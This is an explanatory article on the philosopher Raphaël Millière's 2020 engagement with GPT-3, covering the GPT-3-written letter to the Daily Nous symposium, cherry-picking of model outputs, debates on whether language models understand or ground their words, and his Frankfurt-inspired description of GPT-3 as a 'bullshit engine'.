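# Raphaël Millière on GPT-3 in 2020: the letter to the philosophers and "Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit"

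## GPT-3 and the letter it wrote to nine philosophers

Raphaël Millière is a philosopher of cognitive science who in 2020 was a Presidential Scholar in Society and Neuroscience at Columbia University. That summer he made two short contributions to a public argument about GPT-3, OpenAI's text-writing program. He had GPT-3 reply to nine philosophers who had written about it on the blog Daily Nous, and posted the resulting letter on Twitter. He also wrote an essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020), which called GPT-3 "an artificial bullshit engine", meaning that it produces fluent text regardless of whether it is true.

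The letter is much slighter than "Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit" and is easy to overinterpret. How much it can show depends on how GPT-3 produced text and how people chose which of its texts to publish.

### How GPT-3 produced text

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and that can therefore also write text. The pieces, or tokens, are words and parts of words, and on average a token amounts to about three quarters of an English word. For any stretch of text the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

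P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that real text scores as high as possible on this measure. To write, the software draws a token from the model's predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats with the longer text. On ordinary settings the draw is partly random, so the same opening can lead to different continuations.

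A prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue or answer. When OpenAI (2020) announced its service for outside developers on 11 June, it described the service as "text in, text out". A user could "program" the model by putting a few examples of the desired result in the prompt, and the model would try to match their pattern.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's technical paper (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, the successive stages of its computation. The model was trained on 300 billion tokens from filtered web pages, books and English Wikipedia, and could process at most 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at once. Millière's essay gives the same parameter and layer counts, but David Chalmers, one of the nine philosophers, mistakenly wrote 98 layers. GPT-3 largely reused the design of OpenAI's earlier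 GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

The paper's title refers to GPT-3's ability, gained from its extra size, to perform a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Earlier systems usually needed fine-tuning, a further round of training on thousands of examples, for each new task. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and used only the prompt, which typically contained 10 to 100 worked examples (few-shot), a single example (one-shot), or just an instruction (zero-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3's accuracy was 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. With several examples, it did better than the best fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up.

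GPT-3 in 2020 was a base model. It was trained only to predict text, without the later training that chatbots have since had to make them helpful or honest. A base model continues the text it receives in whatever way that text makes likely.

Few people could try this for themselves. OpenAI kept GPT-3 in a private beta because it could not foresee every misuse and wanted to be able to cut off harmful users. In July 2020 MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, described the company as "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants. OpenAI (2021) did not drop the waiting list until 18 November 2021. Some public services ran on GPT-3, among them the game AI Dungeon, but most people who read GPT-3's prose that summer were reading samples chosen by someone with access.

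### The symposium and its machine replies

Daily Nous, which covers the philosophy profession, published the symposium *Philosophers On GPT-3*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, on 30 July 2020. Annette Zimmermann, a political philosopher then at York, was guest editor. The series it belongs to asks for brief thoughts on a current issue rather than finished papers, and the contributors wrote at very short notice.

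Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, saw "hints of general intelligence" in GPT-3. Amanda Askell, an OpenAI researcher and co-author of the technical paper, explained how the model picks up a task from its prompt. Carlos Montemayor argued that real communication needs forms of attention that such systems lack. Zimmermann wrote about the biases that GPT-3 reproduces from its training text, Justin Khoo about whether the law should protect bots' output as speech, and Regina Rini about a future in which nobody can tell people from programs online. C. Thi Nguyen doubted that companies would train machine artists on any measure subtler than clicks. Henry Shevlin described feeling a twinge of obligation when a simulated Terry Pratchett asked him for help, and Shannon Vallor argued that GPT-3 cannot understand.

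Millière was not one of the nine philosophers. His letter appeared in an update, as one of four replies that people had generated by prompting GPT-3 about the symposium. The other three came from users of the technology forum Hacker News. One reads like a short story whose narrator recognises its own thought process in a paper and then remembers that it is a computer. The narrator of another insists that it is "a cold, calculating machine" and is replying only to defend its honour. The last is written as GPT-3's interview with itself. Some readers liked the replies better than the essays. Stephen Downes, who writes a commentary site on learning and technology, called them the highlights of the page.

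Daily Nous printed three sentences of Millière's letter and linked to the rest on Twitter. In them, GPT-3 wrote that human philosophers tend to believe, wrongly, that "all intelligent behavior is a form of reasoning". It wrote that the mistake is easy to make because reasoning is at the core of most intelligent behaviour, but that such behaviour "can arise through other mechanisms as well".

The excerpt is competently written but philosophically thin. Its three sentences stick to one subject and are consistent, since "most" in the second leaves room for the exceptions in the third. But the third sentence only repeats the denial of the supposed error, without naming a mechanism or giving an example, so the excerpt contains a thesis and a concession but no argument.

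The letter also accuses the philosophers of a claim that none of the nine makes, that all intelligent behaviour is reasoning. Montemayor's account of intelligence rests on attention, and Vallor's on the lifelong social work of making sense of a world. Chalmers comes close to the letter's thesis when he writes that GPT-3 suggests "a potential mindless path" to general intelligence. Daily Nous printed none of the prompts, so its readers can't tell whether Millière's included any text from the nine pieces.

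The letter also does not record an opinion that GPT-3 held. Another reply from the same weeks, which the user sidedwards posted as *GPT-3 on philosophers*, opens by declaring that human thinking involves intentionality and agency and that any attempt to program a computer with these "will never work right". This is hard to reconcile with the letter's relaxed view of how intelligence can arise, though GPT-3 produced both texts. Askell had explained why in the symposium. GPT-3 was trained on text by a great many authors, and it has no settled identity or beliefs that carry over from one prompt to the next. It continues as whichever character the prompt introduces, praising science as Sarah, who likes it, and disparaging it as Bob, who thinks it is nonsense. So a prompt that sets up a machine answering its critics will tend to produce an aggrieved reply.

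### What a chosen output can show

Daily Nous noted above the four replies that the person prompting GPT-3 "usually did this a few times and picked the best reply to post". This is usually called cherry-picking. Daily Nous did not state there how many attempts were behind each reply, or which attempt produced Millière's letter.

The number of attempts can strongly affect how capable a model appears. Suppose, for illustration, that one output in five is good and that attempts are independent. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so five attempts yield at least one good output about 67% of the time. Ten attempts do so about 89% of the time. A model that fails four times in five can therefore have an impressive public record if its users keep trying and publish only the good outputs.

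Selection also makes it harder to tell a good model from a mediocre one. The model above succeeds 20% of the time, so a better model that succeeds 50% of the time is two and a half times as likely to produce a good text in a single attempt. But if the user makes five attempts and posts the best, the better model supplies a good text 97% of the time and the weaker one 67%, a ratio of only about 1.4. Posted successes are therefore still evidence of a model's quality, but much weaker evidence than they appear to be.

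In the comments under the symposium, a reader named Hasen asked Chalmers whether inferring consciousness from GPT-3's size and processing would undercut one of his own arguments against physicalism. Chalmers gave the questions to GPT-3 "until it produced answers I could endorse", which took two or three attempts, and then posted the answers with his own remarks in brackets. One answer was that the number of parameters is no good reason to think a neural network conscious. Chalmers agreed, but added that the number is part of a good reason not to rule consciousness out. Chalmers was open about how he chose the answers, but they can hardly count as independent support for his views because he kept only those he could endorse.

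Askell was more careful. She labelled a comic story about the mathematician Georg Cantor at Hilbert's hotel as cherry-picked, and said a passage on the hard problem of consciousness was the first completion she got. Shevlin warned that the outputs people share online are "subject to obvious selection effects", and that anyone who used the model directly would soon run into non-sequiturs and glaring mistakes.

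Vallor had met one, and it was Millière's doing. Before the symposium he had prompted GPT-3 for an essay on the question "Can AI Be Conscious?", and in her contribution Vallor complained that the program did not even know that such an essay "can't randomly reverse its position every few sentences". She put the fault down to the kind of thing GPT-3 is. A human author treats an essay as a project, and tries to build a position that will survive questions from people who matter to the author. GPT-3, on her account, improvises from a statistical picture of what essays look like. (The student-style essay that Millière mentions in Nautilus has GPT-3 itself as its subject, and no source connects the two.)

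Her example is a real failure, but one essay cannot show that the failure is unavoidable. In a long comment on the symposium, a reader who works on neural networks pointed out that these models keep track of relations across whole documents. Even GPT-2 could follow an opening that promised three points with a "firstly" and a "secondly". If so, GPT-3 loses track of its argument only some of the time, and one would want to know how often. Three sentences from the best of several letters don't help measure this, because they are too short for a reversal to show and someone has already discarded the worse letters.

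### A test without cherry-picking

The obvious remedy is to fix the number of outputs in advance and show all of them to people who do not know which texts the machine wrote. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) did nearly that in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*. With the permission of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on most of his writings (15 books and 269 articles, about three million tokens). They asked Dennett ten questions, and he wrote answers of 40 to 122 words. They then asked the tuned model the same questions, with only the interviewer's question and Dennett's name in the prompt, and collected four answers to each.

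They never chose an answer for its quality, its cleverness or how much it sounded like Dennett. They did discard answers that were much shorter than Dennett's, one that described him in the third person, and one that might have given offence. For two of the questions, they needed 16 and 22 attempts to get four usable answers.

Participants saw five answers to each question and had to pick out Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 25 experts on his work were right 51% of the time, although the researchers had predicted at least 80%. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog, most of them with advanced degrees in the subject, scored 48%. The 98 members of the public, most of whom had never taken a philosophy class, scored 24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. On the crude assumption that the experts either recognised the right answer or picked at random,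 they recognised it about 39% of the time.

The results for individual questions are more revealing than the averages. When asked whether we could build a robot with beliefs, Dennett replied that the best method is still to have a baby. Five of the 25 experts picked that answer, while 11 picked one from the machine about robots at MIT. Experts did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, scoring 80% and 76%, but some participants had noticed that the real Dennett wrote "Dave" and "Jerry".

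Nine of the machine's 40 answers were not chosen by any expert. One of the two that experts rated lowest, on animal suffering, states that one cannot treat a dog badly and, in the next sentence, that one can. This is an example of what Vallor complained about, even though the model had been trained on three million tokens of Dennett. The same procedure also produced answers that experts mistook for Dennett's own, and a user free to choose would have posted only those.

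It is unclear how much of this applies to Millière's letter. The experiment used a model tuned on one author, and nothing on Daily Nous suggests that Millière's GPT-3 was tuned in this way. The answers were at most 146 words long, and participants could not ask follow-up questions. Schwitzgebel and colleagues stress that this was not a Turing test, and they assume that experts would have identified the machine in a real conversation. The result does support a modest claim about the letter, that GPT-3 technology could produce a plausible paragraph of philosophy without anyone picking the best one.

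Philosophers now argue about whether to use GPT-3's successors in their own research. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), the philosopher Dan Kaufman attacked colleagues who hold that the source of a philosophical idea matters no more than the source of a cure for cancer. He argued that philosophy is closer to literature than to science, and that it is "crucial where one's ideas come from". A. B. Jimenez-Cordero replied that much analytic philosophy consists of testing a claim against one objection after another, which is largely mechanical work that AI is bound to excel at.

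Neither of them offers a blind comparison like the one given to the experts on Dennett, so the exchange is evidence of what philosophers expect from current models, not of how well those models write philosophy. Experts probably wouldn't find today's systems easier to catch than GPT-3. Jimenez-Cordero draws a parallel with recent mathematical results proved by AI, but philosophical arguments mostly can't be checked line by line the way proofs can. Schwitzgebel and colleagues faced the same difficulty, and asked readers to tell the machine from Dennett because they had no good way to measure the quality of its philosophy directly.

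## Whether GPT-3 understands what it writes

Vallor took GPT-3's wavering essay on machine consciousness as a sign that understanding is beyond such programs. Millière, who had prompted GPT-3 to write that essay, was more guarded when he discussed the question in Nautilus six weeks later. He wrote that the answer "largely depends on how much we build into the notion of understanding". He did not define the notion, but he explained how GPT-3 represents words and argued that it probably does not represent them as people do.

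### How a program can learn about meaning from text

The explanation starts from the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. In an interview, Millière gives the example of "apple" and "pear", which both often appear next to "juice"; this suggests that they have something in common (Sentience Institute, *Raphaël Millière on large language models*, 2023). If the hypothesis is right, a program could learn a good deal about what words mean from text alone.

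In 2013 an algorithm called word2vec put the idea into practice. It worked through a large collection of news articles, predicting missing words from the words around them. In the process it produced an embedding for each word, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Words from similar contexts ended up with arrows pointing in similar directions. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows a and b:

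cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

To get a · b, one multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

Embeddings can also be added and subtracted. Suppose each word's embedding has only two numbers, the first high for royalty and the second positive for male and negative for female. If we invent the values king (5, 3), man (1, 3), woman (1, −3) and queen (5, −2), then king − man + woman = (5, −3). The cosine between this result and queen is 0.99, compared with 0.76 for woman, 0.47 for king and −0.22 for man, so queen is the closest match. Queen was also the answer with word2vec's real embeddings. But nobody designed word2vec to reserve a number for royalty, and single numbers in a real embedding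 usually have no clear interpretation. Each of GPT-3's embeddings has 12,288 numbers.

Word2vec gives each word one fixed embedding, so the embeddings alone can't distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". GPT-3 uses the Transformer, a later design introduced in 2017, which starts with an embedding for each token and revises it layer by layer based on the other tokens. A mechanism called attention gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the prediction, so "bank" gets a different embedding in a text about rivers than in one about loans. Still, GPT-3's training data and input consist only of text.

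### The argument from the word "dog"

Millière asks his readers how they learned the word "dog". Presumably they saw a dog, or a picture of one, and someone told them what it was. Their concept now includes the knowledge that dogs have four legs, eat meat and bark, most of which they have observed. Set out as premises, his argument runs:

1. People's word meanings contain knowledge that they gained partly by perceiving and exploring the world.
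2. GPT-3's embeddings have no such basis in perception.
3. GPT-3 also lacks the intentions, goals, beliefs and desires that drive human speech.
4. So GPT-3 probably does not represent the meanings of words in the way people do.

The conclusion only compares GPT-3 with people, and leaves open whether its words have some other kind of meaning. Millière thought they might. He wrote that GPT-3 is good at faking human semantic competence, the ability to use words in line with their meanings, and that it may have acquired "its own form of semantic competence" in the process.

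Different ways of learning could in principle produce similar representations, so the argument also needs evidence that they lead to different results. Millière's evidence is that GPT-3 often struggled to give consistent answers to common-sense questions about the visual and physical features of familiar objects. One would expect such mistakes from a system that had only read about dogs. But he gives no error rates, and we can't tell from the mistakes alone whether more text would have prevented them.

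A footnote in the essay addresses a much more sweeping argument, that no computer could understand a language by running a program. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters by their form. The person follows the instructions to answer Chinese text with more Chinese text, but understands none of it. According to Searle, a computer running a program is in the same position.

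Many philosophers reply that the person in the room corresponds only to the computer's central processor. The whole system, including the instructions and the memory, might understand Chinese even if the person does not. Millière notes that people who accept this reply can still disagree about which systems understand, so it does not settle whether GPT-3 does. He does not rely on Searle, and doing so would not help his own argument. If Searle is right, a program connected to a camera would understand no more than GPT-3 does, and how anyone learned the word "dog" would hardly matter.

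### Other views from 2020

Chalmers shared the worry about perception. In the symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues, he wrote that GPT-3 does many things that would require understanding in humans, but "never really connects its words to perception and action". He drew no verdict from this, but suspected that GPT-3 and its successors would force philosophers to break up and rebuild the concept of understanding. Askell asked whether a language model must be able to refer to the world in order to understand, and whether it needs data other than text to refer to the world. Any rebuilt concept of understanding would have to keep these two questions separate. Millière's essay does not separate them, but much of his later work does.

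The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller took a firmer view in a 2020 paper that one reader recommended under the symposium. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023) retells Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Its messages seem to have no meaning beyond what the castaways read into them.

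Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail when asked about objects it had never perceived, for example how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, which counts against the prediction. The claim about meaning does not depend on it, because one can imagine an octopus that always answers convincingly and still doubt that its messages are about coconuts.

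Cameron Buckner, the University of Houston philosopher who noted that even GPT-2 could follow up a promise of three points, thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what GPT-3 has in common with people. In a comment under the symposium, he objected to the impression that GPT-3 was just simple statistics on a vast scale. He argued that it builds dozens of internal representations of every word in its input, and of how the words are related, to predict the next word.

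Buckner imagined a user telling GPT-3 that Bob had died, and that the user and Bob used to talk daily and play Frisbee in the park. GPT-3 answers that Bob was a great man, and the user replies that Bob was their dog. Attention should then shift from the talking to the Frisbee, and the text that follows should suit a dog. Buckner had no access to GPT-3, so he asked someone who did to try it. As a precedent, he cited image-recognition networks, which people used to dismiss as biologically implausible until neuroscientists compared their inner layers with the primate visual system and found similar features at similar depths. Nobody yet knew whether the same was true of GPT-3 and human language.

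This is a good reason not to be confident in Millière's conclusion, though he had put it cautiously and had credited GPT-3 with intricate internal representations. Later tests of GPT-3 gave Buckner some support. In a 2022 experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Patel and Pavlick showed the model some colour words with their numerical screen codes, then asked for the codes of other colour words. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that its colour vocabulary had much the same structure as colours themselves. Colour codes are common on the web, so GPT-3 may have memorised some. But it also handled words like "left" and "north" in small text grids, including rotated ones.

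Vallor's objection would still apply if GPT-3 could see. For her, understanding is a lifelong social labour in which people build and repair the bonds of sense that tie them to each other and to a world. She argues that GPT-3 cannot do this work because it has "no history or trajectory", and she expected its more powerful successor to fail in the same way. This is a demanding notion of understanding. Vallor denies that she is moving the goalposts, because in her view intelligence breaks down without this labour. But that is partly an empirical claim, and a model that could defend one position through a long argument without any such history would count against it.

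### Reference without perception

By 2023 Millière had a more precise account of semantic competence, a term he told Sentience Institute he preferred to "understanding" because some people take understanding to require conscious experience. He divided it into inferential competence, which relates words to other words, as in giving a definition or a paraphrase, and referential competence, which connects words to things, as in pointing out a dog in the street or passing the salt. He credited language models with a good deal of inferential competence and argued, more controversially, that some have a little referential competence. Asked whether they understand language, he said that they clearly do not understand it as humans do.

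The argument about reference comes from his work with Dimitri Coelho Mollo, a philosopher at Umeå University. It concerns grounding, which is whatever connects a word to the thing in the world that it is about. Researchers use the term in several ways, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects, in the case of "dog" |
|---|---|
| Referential | The word and actual dogs |
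| Sensorimotor | The word and stored sights, sounds or movements |
| Relational | The word and other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of the word in a conversation |
| Epistemic | The word and a store of facts about dogs |

The 2020 argument was about sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière now hold that only referential grounding matters to whether a model's words are about anything, because linking a word to an image just links one internal representation to another. They imagine a model that learns to predict recordings of everything people sense and do over a lifetime. Its word "dog" would be richly connected to barking and fur, but the model, like GPT-3, would be trained to predict the next item in data that other beings had produced.

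On their account, referential grounding has two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have been selected, by evolution, learning or training, because it carries that information. Text can satisfy the first condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because others have told them about it, and a language model also gets its information from other people. "Dog" was therefore a convenient example for the 2020 essay, since people learn many words without perceiving what the words refer to. Still, a person who reads about uranium has seen and touched many other things, whereas a text-only model depends on other people's reports for everything.

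The clearest case of the selection condition is further training for accuracy. In their 2025 revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a simplified version in which judges compare pairs of answers and mark the more truthful one. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Internal states that help the model get the facts right persist because they track those facts. If the model later answers that Berlin is the capital of France, it has failed by a standard outside language. It can still refer to France when it makes such mistakes, as a person can.

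GPT-3 in 2020 was a base model and had received no such training. The later theory is therefore mostly consistent with the doubts in the 2020 essay, but for a different reason, because it attributes the problem to the lack of any training in which success depended on truth. There may be exceptions in narrow domains. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello, and found that it had developed internal states that encoded the board. When they altered those states to flip a piece, the predicted moves changed to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes produce reference.

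Coelho Mollo and Millière accept an odd consequence of their emphasis on history. If a model had the same parameters as a trained one by pure chance, it would write the same text, but its words would refer to nothing. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the related question of whether language models might be just as successful without referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer a similar objection by separating the quality of a model's output from whether that output has meaning of its own. Their answer is consistent, but it implies that even impressively fluent writing is no evidence that the words refer to anything.

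Others reject the conclusion. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that only a speaker's intentions can settle which of an expression's many possible interpretations is correct, and that language models have no intentions. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, holds that the problem remains unsolved. A reader of the Brains Blog, where Coelho Mollo and Millière discussed their paper in 2026, objected that a thermometer also correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that grounded states amount to understanding, so this objection does not apply to their paper. They note that neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding anything about them.

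Millière no longer treats perception as the key to grounding. The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) states that language models can meet both conditions "even without multimodality or embodiment", that is, without images or a body. He still thinks perception matters for resembling people. In the 2023 interview he used the "dog" example again and said that more human-like systems would have to learn as children do, by acting on the world and seeing what happens. His 2020 conclusion was also about resemblance, so he has not had to give it up.

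### Models that see and act

Two of the 2020 premises fit GPT-3 much better than they fit current models. Many systems now process images as well as text, but on Millière's account this changes less than one might think. A model that learns to match pictures with captions may only be relating one kind of data to another. A robot body is not enough either. In SayCan, a language model broke down requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but SayCan's developers did not train the model on whether the robot succeeded.

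Newer robot models come closer to the way a child learns the word "dog". In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training combines images, language, body position and actions. Some internal states in these models persist because they help the robot choose actions that work.

The premise about goals also fits newer systems less well. Millière wrote in 2020 that GPT-3's utterances have no "purpose", which suits a program that merely continues a text better than a model that writes a message as one step in a task, using tools and a memory of earlier steps. Such a model also has some of the history that Vallor found missing, although a stored record of past work is very different from a life among other people. Philosophers still disagree about whether these systems have beliefs and desires of their own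 or only carry out their users' aims.

It is also unclear what exactly would do the understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether representational content belongs to the base model, to a planning module or to the whole system of model, memory and tools. The reply to Searle's Chinese room raised much the same issue about whether the person or the whole room understands Chinese. They add that a model's content might not match human concepts at all, because its training differs so much from a human life. If so, Millière's remark that GPT-3 had its own form of semantic competence may have been more literally true than it sounded in 2020.

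## Why Millière called GPT-3 a bullshit engine

In Nautilus, Millière left open how far GPT-3 understands language, because he thought its ability to fool readers mattered either way. He described its output using Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, a 1986 philosophical essay that became a surprise bestseller as a short book in 2005.

### Bullshit, lies, mistakes and fiction

For Frankfurt, the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are". This indifference is the speaker's attitude, so the same sentence can be bullshit from one person and not from another. Suppose a bridge can safely carry five tonnes, and four people say "This bridge can carry ten tonnes". An engineer who has misread the plans is honestly mistaken. A contractor who knows the real limit and wants to hide it is lying. A tour guide who doesn't know the limit and only wants to seem well informed is bullshitting.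 An actor who says it in a play is doing none of these things, because nobody takes the line as a report about a bridge. Frankfurt makes a similar exception for bull sessions, in which friends try out opinions on religion or sex and nobody assumes they mean what they say.

Suppose new tests show that the bridge can carry ten tonnes after all. The engineer was right by luck, and the contractor told the truth by accident, but the guide was still bullshitting. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy of the real thing but is still wrong because of how it was made.

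Unlike a liar, who has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, a bullshitter can ignore it, and Frankfurt thinks that people who bullshit a lot may lose the habit of attending to the facts. That is why he calls bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies are. Millière quotes this verdict but justifies it differently, by saying that good bullshitters blend accurate and inaccurate information. His reason applies more easily to GPT-3, which has only ever predicted text and so never had a habit of attending to the facts.

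Frankfurt is less clear about whether indifference is enough. He also writes that the bullshitter's only indispensable feature is that he "misrepresents what he is up to", as the guide does by pretending to inform the tourists. Yet one of his main examples involves hardly any pretence. After having her tonsils out, Fania Pascal told her friend, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He answered in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt takes him to be objecting that she was not even trying to be accurate. Pascal was not hiding an agenda, and she was probably just trying to be colourful.

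### The argument about GPT-3

Millière defines bullshit as "speech intended to persuade without regard for truth". He grants that GPT-3 doesn't intend to deceive or convince anyone, but argues that it resembles a human bullshitter because it has "no intrinsic concern for truth or falsity". Some of its training text is mostly accurate, and a well-chosen prompt can make accurate answers more likely. But its statements can sound right and still be false, so someone has to check them.

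GPT-3 meets only half of the definition. It has no concern for truth, but it isn't trying to persuade anyone, which Millière's own account of bullshitting requires. He may have noticed this, since he writes only that GPT-3 is "like" a human bullshitter and calls it an engine. But this one likeness doesn't show much, because a pair of dice has no concern for truth either, and dice don't bullshit.

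Millière was not the first to apply the word "bullshit" to GPT-3. In the symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues, on 30 July 2020, Vallor compared the program to a job candidate who passes an interview by repeating phrases from the chief executive's memoir, and wrote that it "spins some pretty good bullshit". On 22 August, Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, called it "a fluent spouter of bullshit". Others may have used the word before Vallor. Millière added the link to Frankfurt, whom neither of these earlier pieces mentions. The term "post-truth" appears only in the magazine's subtitle, not in his text, so it may not be his.

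Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, both of New York University, supported the charge with examples. In one, someone with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), they listed all 157 of their tests and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the tests to be hard and had dropped any that the GPT-3-based game AI Dungeon handled well. The examples show that GPT-3 could produce confident nonsense, but not how often it did so in ordinary use.

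### Does bullshit need a bullshitter?

The simplest way to repair Millière's argument is to drop the intention to persuade. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) distinguishes soft bullshit, which involves only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives. The tour guide produces hard bullshit, while GPT-3, as Millière describes it, produces soft bullshit. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an experimental study of language models, drew on this distinction.

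This repair needs a further condition to exclude the dice. Frankfurt's discussion of Pascal suggests that the activity must be one in which the difference between true and false is crucial, as it was when she described how she felt. By that standard, GPT-3 produces bullshit when it continues an encyclopedia article but not when it continues a fairy tale. Millière likewise thought that GPT-3 was at its best in fiction, where accuracy matters less. But the program draws likely tokens in both cases, so whether the result is bullshit depends partly on what readers take the text to be.

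Bullshit may not even require indifference to the truth. A minister might answer a question about hospital closures with ten minutes of figures on new ambulances. Most listeners would call this bullshit, even if the minister took great care to say only true things. Frankfurt's definition seems to fit one common kind of bullshit but not every kind.

G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), reached much the same view by a different argument. The Oxford English Dictionary lists two meanings of the noun, "nonsense, rubbish" and "trivial or insincere talk or writing". Cohen thought Frankfurt had explained something close to the second and ignored the first. In the first sense, bullshit is a property of the text, whatever the author's state of mind, so nonsense is still bullshit when an honest person believes it and repeats it.

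Cohen was mainly interested in academic writing so obscure that nobody can make it clear without turning it into a different claim, though his definition might seem ideal for a machine because it ignores the author's mind. One sign of this obscurity is that the text sounds equally plausible with a "not" added. GPT-3's grape-juice story is not bullshit by this test, because its ending is clear and adding a "not" would make it sensible. Cohen also allowed for other kinds of bullshit, including arguments that are grossly deficient in logic or in their use of evidence, and some of GPT-3's output fits that description better. Millière ends his essay with a passage in which GPT-3 writes of bullshitting that "even when it is harmless, it still has some serious consequences", which comes close to contradicting itself.

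Cohen's definition would change what Millière's label means. If bullshit is a defect in a text, people have to check each output separately, and a true and sensible answer from GPT-3 is not bullshit. Millière follows Frankfurt in holding that bullshit can be true. He calls GPT-3's closing passage "more bullshit" and adds that it "fittingly rings true". He objects to how GPT-3 produces text, so he can't adopt Cohen's definition without giving up his general claim about GPT-3.

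The intention to persuade could also belong to the people who design or use GPT-3. According to Liang and colleagues, Bergstrom and Ogbunu define the bullshit of language models by what the designers intend, because they think that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. For GPT-3 in 2020, it is more natural to consider what the users intend, since its designers offered a general tool for continuing text. An applicant who has GPT-3 write a cover letter full of admiration for a company they have never heard of is bullshitting in Frankfurt's full sense. GPT-3 is then literally an engine, a machine that does the work for someone else. But the same user could ask it for a sonnet, or check every sentence of the letter before sending it, so on this reading GPT-3 is useful to bullshitters, but not everything it writes is bullshit.

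Soft bullshit is the closest match to what Millière wrote, and he would have to drop only the words "intended to persuade". It also replaces the dispute about a word with the testable claim that a model's output does not depend on what is true.

### What training to predict text rewards

For a base model like GPT-3, a small calculation supports the claim. At each step of training, the model's loss, or penalty, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that the training texts often contain the words "Seen from the Moon, the Great Wall of China is", and that 70% of them continue with "visible", which is false, and 30% with "invisible". If the model gives "visible" the probability q and "invisible" the rest, its average loss is:

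L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.7, where the loss is lowest, at about 0.61. A model that gave the falsehood a probability of only 1% would have a loss of about 3.23, so training would push it back towards the popular mistake. If the percentages were reversed, training with the same formula would push it towards the truth, because only the frequencies matter. A user who drew the next word at random would get the falsehood 70% of the time, and one who always took the most probable word would get it every time.

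Real training is less crude, because the model also sees what comes before the sentence. Perhaps 95% of trivia pages contain the falsehood and only 5% of astronomy textbooks do. A model that can tell the two apart lowers its loss by matching the rate in each, so training favours internal states that reflect how reliable a text is likely to be. This is one way a good prompt can steer GPT-3 towards accuracy. It is also why Millière's word "intrinsic" matters. A base model may track the truth where that helps it predict text, and depart from it where the text is likely to be wrong.

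Some theorists build this feature into their definitions. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in a framework Kalai and Vempala proposed in 2024, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if and only if it generates statements that are not in Wikipedia. It would be hallucinating if it generated a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's errors, which would count as a fact.

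Cleaner training text would not be enough to make a base model reliable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mainly from OpenAI, prove that base models will make errors even if everything in their training data is true. They imagine a quiz made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, and use the model to mark it, accepting any statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. They then show that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it gets the quiz wrong. (The exact bound subtracts two terms that are usually small, one of which measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated.)

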